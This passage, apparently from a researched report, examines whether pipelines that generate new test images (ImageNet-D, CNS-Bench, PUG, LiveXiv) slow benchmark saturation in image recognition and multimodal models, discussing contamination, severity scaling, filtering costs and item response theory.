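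The results for object recognition are more encouraging. When Zhao and colleagues grouped questions by skill and type of scene, most groups that involved identifying objects had a fitted e∞ of 0.001, the lowest value they allowed. None of these groups exceeded 0.18, compared with 0.78 for questions that required reasoning about aerial or satellite scenes. Average error in identifying objects should therefore keep falling as models grow, although some questions may never improve.

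Filtering out easy questions raises the share that models keep failing. Removing only the easiest fifth of Zhao and colleagues' cases would raise that share from 31% to 38%, and it could be far higher in a set like ImageNet-Hard, which keeps only images that models got wrong. Some of these questions may be defective, like many of those that every model failed in *MMGist*.

Even if accuracy does stop rising with model size, the limit may not last, because better training can raise accuracy without making models larger. Sun and colleagues' models improved from 79.6% to 82.2% on ObjectNet as they grew from 5 billion to 18 billion parameters. A year later, SigLIP 2 reached 88.0% with an image network of 1.1 billion parameters.

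## Do pipelines that can generate new test images slow saturation?

No published evidence yet shows that generating new test images slows saturation in image recognition. The best evidence would come from rerunning a pipeline after newer models appear and testing those models on the new images. The search found no such test for ImageNet-D, PUG or any other generator of recognition tests. Shabtay, Maia Polo and colleagues (2024) published several rounds of questions in *LiveXiv*, but these are about figures and tables in scientific papers, and the tested models date from 2024 or earlier.

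Whether a pipeline could slow saturation depends on how developers use it. They can generate new images with the same recipe, which prevents models from succeeding by memorising the test. They can select new images that current models get wrong, which lowers scores again but makes old and new scores hard to compare. Or they can increase the severity of a change such as snow, which leaves more room for improvement until nobody can recognise the object.

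### Fresh images of the same kind

Test images often end up in training data. Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Dynamic Multimodal Evaluation with Flexible Complexity by Vision-Language Bootstrapping*, searched three public training collections for pictures very similar to those in three popular tests of multimodal models. They found close matches for up to 84% of a test's images, depending on the test and the collection. For up to 33%, the matching picture's caption also revealed the answer. A close match isn't always the same picture, so models may have memorised far fewer than 84%.

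A large enough generator removes this problem. *Task Me Anything* (2024) describes one that can produce over 750 million different visual questions, far too many for a developer to leak by accident. But a model that has become better at recognising objects will do as well on new images as on old ones. CLIP ViT-L/14 already recognised about 94% of unselected images from ImageNet-D's pipeline, so a new batch of them would be nearly solved on release. There is also no sign of a large benefit in text benchmarks, where Akhtar and colleagues found no significant difference in saturation between templated tests and others.

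Fresh samples can still help tell the best models apart. Suppose two models have true accuracies of 98.0% and 98.5%. On 5,000 images, the standard error of the difference is about 0.26 points, so the half-point lead could be chance. On 50,000 images, the lead is about six standard errors. Extra images stop helping once the remaining mistakes come mostly from faulty images. If 1% of the images don't show the intended object, a half-point lead may only reflect how the models guess on those.

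### Selecting against newer models

Repeating ImageNet-D's selection with the best models of 2026 would lower scores again, because the models used for selection would start with a score of zero. *ArenaBencher* (2025) automates this kind of renewal for text benchmarks. A language model writes variants of existing questions, a separate model checks the answers, and the program keeps the variants that several target models get wrong. The new versions were harder and still separated the models fairly well. The paper leaves tests with images to future work.

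The drawback is that scores on the old and new sets can't be compared to measure progress. If the best model scores 73% on the old set and a newer one scores 40% on the new set, the newer model may still be better. *Agent Island* (2026) makes the same point about replacing saturated tasks with harder ones. It avoids the problem by having language models compete in a game, where a stronger opponent always makes winning harder. Object recognition has no obvious equivalent, because two models tie if they both name a backpack correctly.

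Each round of selection also requires more generated pictures as models improve. CLIP ViT-L/14 misclassified so few of ImageNet-D's generated pictures that the pool must have held at least 107,000 to yield the final 4,835. If models made half as many mistakes, yielding the same number would require about twice as many pictures.

Better models also leave a higher share of faulty pictures among those selected. Suppose that 1% of generated pictures don't show the intended object, and that 90% of these pass the selection because the models "fail" on them. Guo's formula for wrong labels then gives:

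| Share of all pictures that pass the selection | Share of selected pictures with a wrong label |
|---|---|
| 5% | 18% |
| 2% | 45% |
| 1% | 90% |

In the last row, human checkers would throw away nine pictures for every one they kept.

*Scaling Test-Time Robustness of Vision-Language Models via Self-Critical Inference Framework* (2026) chooses a separate hard subset for each model. Part of each subset is questions that the model gets wrong in the same way with the real image and with a dummy image, which suggests it is answering from the wording alone. Models can't be ranked by their accuracy on these subsets, since each faces different questions, but they can be ranked by the size of the subsets. A model that fails in this way on 5% of the original questions is doing better than one that fails on 15%.

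A developer who repeats ImageNet-D's selection could also publish each model's error rate on the unselected pool. Those rates would be comparable across rounds, but they would show how close the pool is to being solved.

### Turning up the severity

*CNS-Bench* (Dünkel, Jesslen et al., 2025) is the most developed attempt to control severity. Its images show 100 ImageNet classes under 14 changes. Eight are styles, such as cartoon, tattoo and plush toy, and six are weather or atmospheric conditions, such as heavy snow, fog and sandstorm. Each image has an unchanged version and five versions with increasingly strong changes, from 0.5 to 2.5 on the benchmark's scale.

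The pipeline generates images with Stable Diffusion 2.0. Plain class names produced images that didn't match ImageNet well, so the pipeline instead prompts with a text embedding for each class, fitted to ImageNet's own photographs. A ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet recognised 74% of the resulting images, compared with 68% of those made from plain names.

To control a change, they trained small sets of extra weights called LoRA adapters, one for each pair of class and change. An adapter learns the difference between, for example, "pelican" and "pelican in heavy snow". The severity s determines how strongly it acts:

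weights used = original weights + s × adapter weights

A diffusion model generates an image by removing random noise step by step, and the early steps largely determine the layout. Dünkel and colleagues left the adapter off for the first quarter of the steps, so the pelican keeps roughly the same shape and position as the snow builds up around it.

This design gives each model a failure point on each picture, the lowest severity at which it names the wrong class. Failure points can reveal differences that a single accuracy figure hides. For example, failures built up gradually under snow, but many came suddenly at severity 1.5 under the cartoon style. Dünkel and colleagues suggest that models may have switched to answering "comic book", which is an ImageNet class, so some of these failures may be partly a labelling problem.

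They tested more than 40 classifiers. The table shows average accuracy over all 14 changes for six of them.

| Model | No change | 1.0 | 1.5 | 2.0 | 2.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 91% | 89% | 85% | 80% | 72% |
| DeiT3-B | 91% | 90% | 88% | 84% | 79% |
| ConvNeXt-B | 93% | 92% | 89% | 85% | 79% |
| ConvNeXtV2-Huge | 94% | 93% | 91% | 89% | 84% |
| CLIP ViT-L/14 | 87% | 87% | 86% | 85% | 82% |
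| DINOv2-L | 92% | 91% | 91% | 89% | 86% |

The ranking changes with severity. ResNet-50 beat CLIP by 4 points on the unchanged pictures but trailed it by 10 at the highest severity. On the painting style, an ordinary vision transformer did better than the other architectures at low severity and worse at high severity. On the cartoon style, however, the order stayed the same at every severity.

Increasing the severity raises error rates much less for strong models than for weak ones. Between no change and the strongest change, ResNet-50's error rate rises from 9% to 28%, but DINOv2-L's rises only from 8% to 14%. The best accuracy at the hardest setting was therefore already 86% when the benchmark came out, compared with 22% for the best image-text model on ImageNet-D. By El Filali and Bedar's rule, the benchmark was too easy at release.

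Dünkel and colleagues also compared how much accuracy models lose relative to AlexNet, whose loss is set to 1. Among networks of similar size trained on the same photographs, VMamba, a recent design, lost least (0.57), followed by DeiT3 (0.61), ConvNeXt (0.69), ResNet-152 (0.79) and an ordinary vision transformer (0.93). They conclude that training first on unlabelled images improves robustness more than adding labelled ones, but their results support this for only two of the three such methods they tried. DeiT3, which is also a vision transformer but trained only on labelled photographs, lost less accuracy than all three, so the details of training seem to matter at least as much.

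### When the object disappears

Severity can't rise indefinitely, because a strong enough change destroys the object. Dünkel and colleagues tested this on snow and cartoon pictures, with two people annotating each picture that wasn't easy for models. Of the 2,966 pictures that showed the object before any change, 2,740 (92%) still counted as clear examples at severity 1.5, but only 2,110 (71%) did at 2.5.

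They therefore needed an automatic filter, which runs four checks on each picture and rejects it if two fail. Two checks use CLIP to compare the picture with a caption, and the other two use CLIP and DINOv2 image features to compare it with its unchanged version.

| Filter | Bad pictures removed | Good pictures wrongly removed |
|---|---|---|
| CLIP captions only | 90% | 36% |
| All four checks | 88% | 12% |

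The caption filter's main fault is that it discards valid but difficult images, which makes models look more robust than they are. Dünkel and colleagues found that ResNet-50's accuracy fell less on images that passed the caption filter than on images approved by people.

The better filter still passes some pictures that don't clearly show the object. At the highest severity, 29% of pictures have this problem before filtering, and if the filter's error rates hold there, about 5% of those that pass would still have it. In a separate check, people rejected only 1% of 300 random pictures from the finished benchmark, but that sample covered every severity. The highest achievable accuracy at the highest severity is therefore probably between 95% and 99%, roughly 9 to 13 points above DINOv2-L's.

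The filter may also favour CLIP and DINOv2, two of the models tested, because it removes pictures that either one flags as doubtful. This could partly explain their small losses. ImageNet-D, by contrast, kept pictures that CLIP got wrong.

At low severity, the changes are often too weak to test much. People could clearly identify the change in only 24% of pictures at severity 1.0, compared with 84% at 2.5. Raising the severity by one step strengthened the change in 73% of cases, as measured by CLIP, so the steps are uneven and some have no effect.

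Generated weather may also be easier than real weather. Dünkel and colleagues trained a ResNet-50 on photographs from OOD-CV, a benchmark of ten kinds of object. It recognised 68% of the objects in OOD-CV's real bad-weather photographs but about 95% in generated ones up to severity 1.5, and its accuracy stayed above 68% even in stronger generated weather. They attribute this to other problems in the real photographs, such as poor quality and partly hidden objects. That is plausible, but it also means that high accuracy on generated weather doesn't guarantee high accuracy on real bad-weather photographs.

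### Harder versions of existing questions

Yang and colleagues apply a similar idea to multimodal language models by editing existing questions. Their program can add or remove an object in the picture, or extend the scene beyond its original edges. It can also reword the question or add helpful or irrelevant text. The easiest combination removes an object and adds a helpful description, while the hardest adds an object and an irrelevant passage.

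The table shows results for four of the eight models they tested on MMBench and on MM-Vet, another general test of image understanding.

| Model | MMBench: easy / original / hard | MM-Vet: easy / original / hard |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 86.3% / 85.3% / 79.6% | 77.2% / 73.9% / 43.7% |
| InternVL-2 | 88.2% / 86.8% / 78.0% | 68.2% / 54.5% / 36.3% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 85.2% / 82.4% / 69.0% | 75.9% / 70.8% / 26.1% |
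| DeepSeek-VL | 83.1% / 78.3% / 73.8% | 64.0% / 41.9% / 22.9% |

The harder versions leave more room for improvement, especially on MM-Vet, and they change the ranking. Claude 3.5 Sonnet falls from fourth of the eight models on the original MMBench to last on the hard version.

But some of the extra difficulty comes from the text. On MME, a set of yes-or-no questions, the irrelevant passage alone lowered accuracy more than the added object did for seven of nine models. A model could therefore score poorly on the hard version because of the passage, even if it interprets the image correctly.

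The edits can also make the original answer wrong, for instance if a new object covers the one the question is about. Yang and colleagues had InternVL-2 check every edited question, and went back to the original after five failed attempts. InternVL-2 was also one of the models they tested, so its errors may have affected which edits were kept.

*KBE-DME* (2025) uses extra knowledge to rebuild visual questions at several levels of difficulty, but a question that requires more knowledge doesn't necessarily have a harder image. *MMBench-Live* (2026) warns that editing questions can change their meaning and make scores less comparable, and that generated images may differ from real ones. Its pipeline instead collects recent real images and writes new questions about them.

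### What new images cost

Generating new test images takes relatively little computing time. *PUG* rendered about 200,000 pictures of animals in roughly an hour on 64 graphics processors (GPUs), or about one second of GPU time per picture. CNS-Bench took about 350 GPU-hours to generate 420,000 pictures, of which 192,168 remained after filtering, so each usable picture took less than seven seconds of GPU time. Training the 1,400 adapters took another 2,000 GPU-hours, but a second batch with the same classes and changes could reuse them.

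Generating more images is easier than making them varied and checking them. Rendering the same toaster again takes almost no effort, but testing whether a vision model recognises other toasters requires more 3D models. *PUG* used some purchased 3D models and scenes. Some changes are also difficult to render, and Dünkel and colleagues give snow as an example. Image generators can produce new toasters and snow, but someone then has to confirm that the toaster is there. A partial check of ImageNet-D's labels took about 30,000 individual judgements.

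An automatic filter like the one for CNS-Bench lowers that cost. It works less well for a test that keeps only the hardest images, because the bad images it misses make up a larger share of those kept.

### Training on the test's own generator

Anyone who can generate new test images can also generate training images. Zhang and colleagues took images from ImageNet-D's pipeline that their surrogate models had recognised and used them to further train a small network, ResNet-18. For comparison, they trained another copy on additional ImageNet photographs.

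| Extra training images | ImageNet | ObjectNet | ImageNet-D |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 55.68% | 21.51% | 8.60% |
| ImageNet photographs | 59.78% | 24.78% | 10.40% |
| Easy generated pictures | 56.56% | 26.12% | 27.86% |

Part of the improvement carried over to real photographs, since the generated pictures raised accuracy on ObjectNet slightly more than the extra ImageNet photographs did. But accuracy rose 19 points on ImageNet-D and less than 5 on ObjectNet, so the network probably also learned something specific to the pipeline, such as Stable Diffusion's style or its usual way of drawing certain backgrounds. New test images from the same pipeline would not remove that advantage.

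Dünkel and colleagues found a larger benefit on real images. They trained a ResNet-50 further on a mix of their own generated images and ImageNet photographs. Its accuracy on ImageNet-R rose from 27.3% to 37.6%, while its ImageNet accuracy fell by 2 points. ImageNet-R contains many of the same styles as the generated images, such as cartoons and tattoos, so the training data resembled the test data. The result suggests that developers could saturate CNS-Bench quickly by training on images from its generator.

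Developers may be able to slow saturation by publishing their pipeline but keeping some of the backgrounds or image changes secret. *PUG* trained a ResNet-50 on rendered pictures of 70 animals against 50 backgrounds. It got more than 99% right on the training pictures but about 80% on pictures with 14 backgrounds it had never seen. With only 30 backgrounds in training, it did much worse on the rest. A network trained on hundreds of backgrounds might cope with the secret ones too, but by then it would have learned something useful.

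### Do better image generators make better tests?

Zhang and colleagues expected their approach to work better as image generators improved. Adamkiewicz, Moser and colleagues give a reason to doubt this in *When Pretty Isn't Useful* (2026). They used 13 open generators released between 2022 and 2025 to make training images for 200 ImageNet classes, trained a ResNet-50 on each set, and tested each model on real photographs.

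Newer generators tended to produce worse training data. Training on pictures from Stable Diffusion 1.5 (2022) gave 45.5% accuracy, compared with 9.9% for pictures from Qwen-Image (2025) and 73.0% for real photographs. The newer pictures looked better, but they often showed one large object in the centre against a plain or blurred background, and pictures of the same class were too similar.

This is only indirect evidence about tests, because a picture can be poor training material and still be hard to recognise. More relevantly, Adamkiewicz and colleagues also trained a classifier on real photographs and tested it on generated ones. Its accuracy was higher on pictures from newer generators. A test made by prompting a newer generator with only "a goldfish" would therefore probably saturate sooner.

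Robustness tests require more than that, however. ImageNet-D's prompts name a particular background, texture or material, and newer generators follow such instructions better, so they should produce fewer mislabeled pictures. Adamkiewicz and colleagues found that detailed captions restored much of the missing variety, though they barely improved the unrealistic fine textures. Jia and colleagues searched for difficult prompts and, even with a recent generator, produced pictures that CLIP often misclassified. The choice of prompts may therefore matter more than the age of the generator.

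Switching to a newer generator also changes the test. If scores then rise, the models may have improved or the images may have become easier. Only retesting older models on the new images can distinguish the two.

### The one pipeline with several rounds

LiveXiv shows how retesting can work. For the first round, Shabtay and colleagues took figures and tables from 250 recent scientific papers and had GPT-4o write multiple-choice questions about them. They removed about 30% of the questions because a language model could answer them without the picture. Claude then checked the remaining answers. In a sample, this check removed 38.5% of the faulty questions but only about 6% of the good ones. The two filters left 16,328 questions.

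Four more rounds followed, three from newer papers and one from papers more than ten years old. The questions stayed about equally difficult from one round to the next. Claude scored highest in the first round, with 75% on figures and 84% on tables. The ranking stayed the same when Claude wrote the questions and GPT-4o checked them, which suggests that Claude's lead did not come from its role as the checker.

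To avoid testing every model again in each round, Shabtay and colleagues use a formula from educational testing:

P(correct) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(θ − β)))

θ is the model's skill and β is the question's difficulty. If they are equal, the model has a 50% chance of answering correctly. If its skill is one unit higher than the difficulty, the chance is 73%. Testing three to five of the older models on the new questions was enough to estimate their difficulty and predict the other models' scores fairly accurately. This cut the number of models to retest by about 75% to 85%.

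The method becomes less efficient as a test saturates. The amount of information a question provides about a model's skill is proportional to p(1 − p), where p is the model's chance of answering correctly. This product is 0.25 when p is 50% but about 0.05 when p is 95%, so measuring skill with the same precision takes about five times as many questions.

The same method could in principle link the old ImageNet-D to a new version selected against newer models. But the formula assumes that an image is equally difficult for all models of the same skill, and using particular models to select the images breaks that assumption for those models. The models tested on both sets should therefore come from other families.

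LiveXiv's stable difficulty makes its rounds comparable, but it doesn't show that new questions slow saturation. A later model that reads charts almost perfectly would score close to 100% on every round. To measure any benefit, researchers would have to test older and newer models on both the original images and a fresh batch generated the same way. If the newer models gained 20 points on the original images but only 12 on the fresh ones, about 8 points probably came from exposure to the test, and using fresh images would have kept that much room for improvement. If they gained 20 points on both, fresh images would not have helped. Dünkel and colleagues have published their adapters, so anyone could run this comparison on CNS-Bench.
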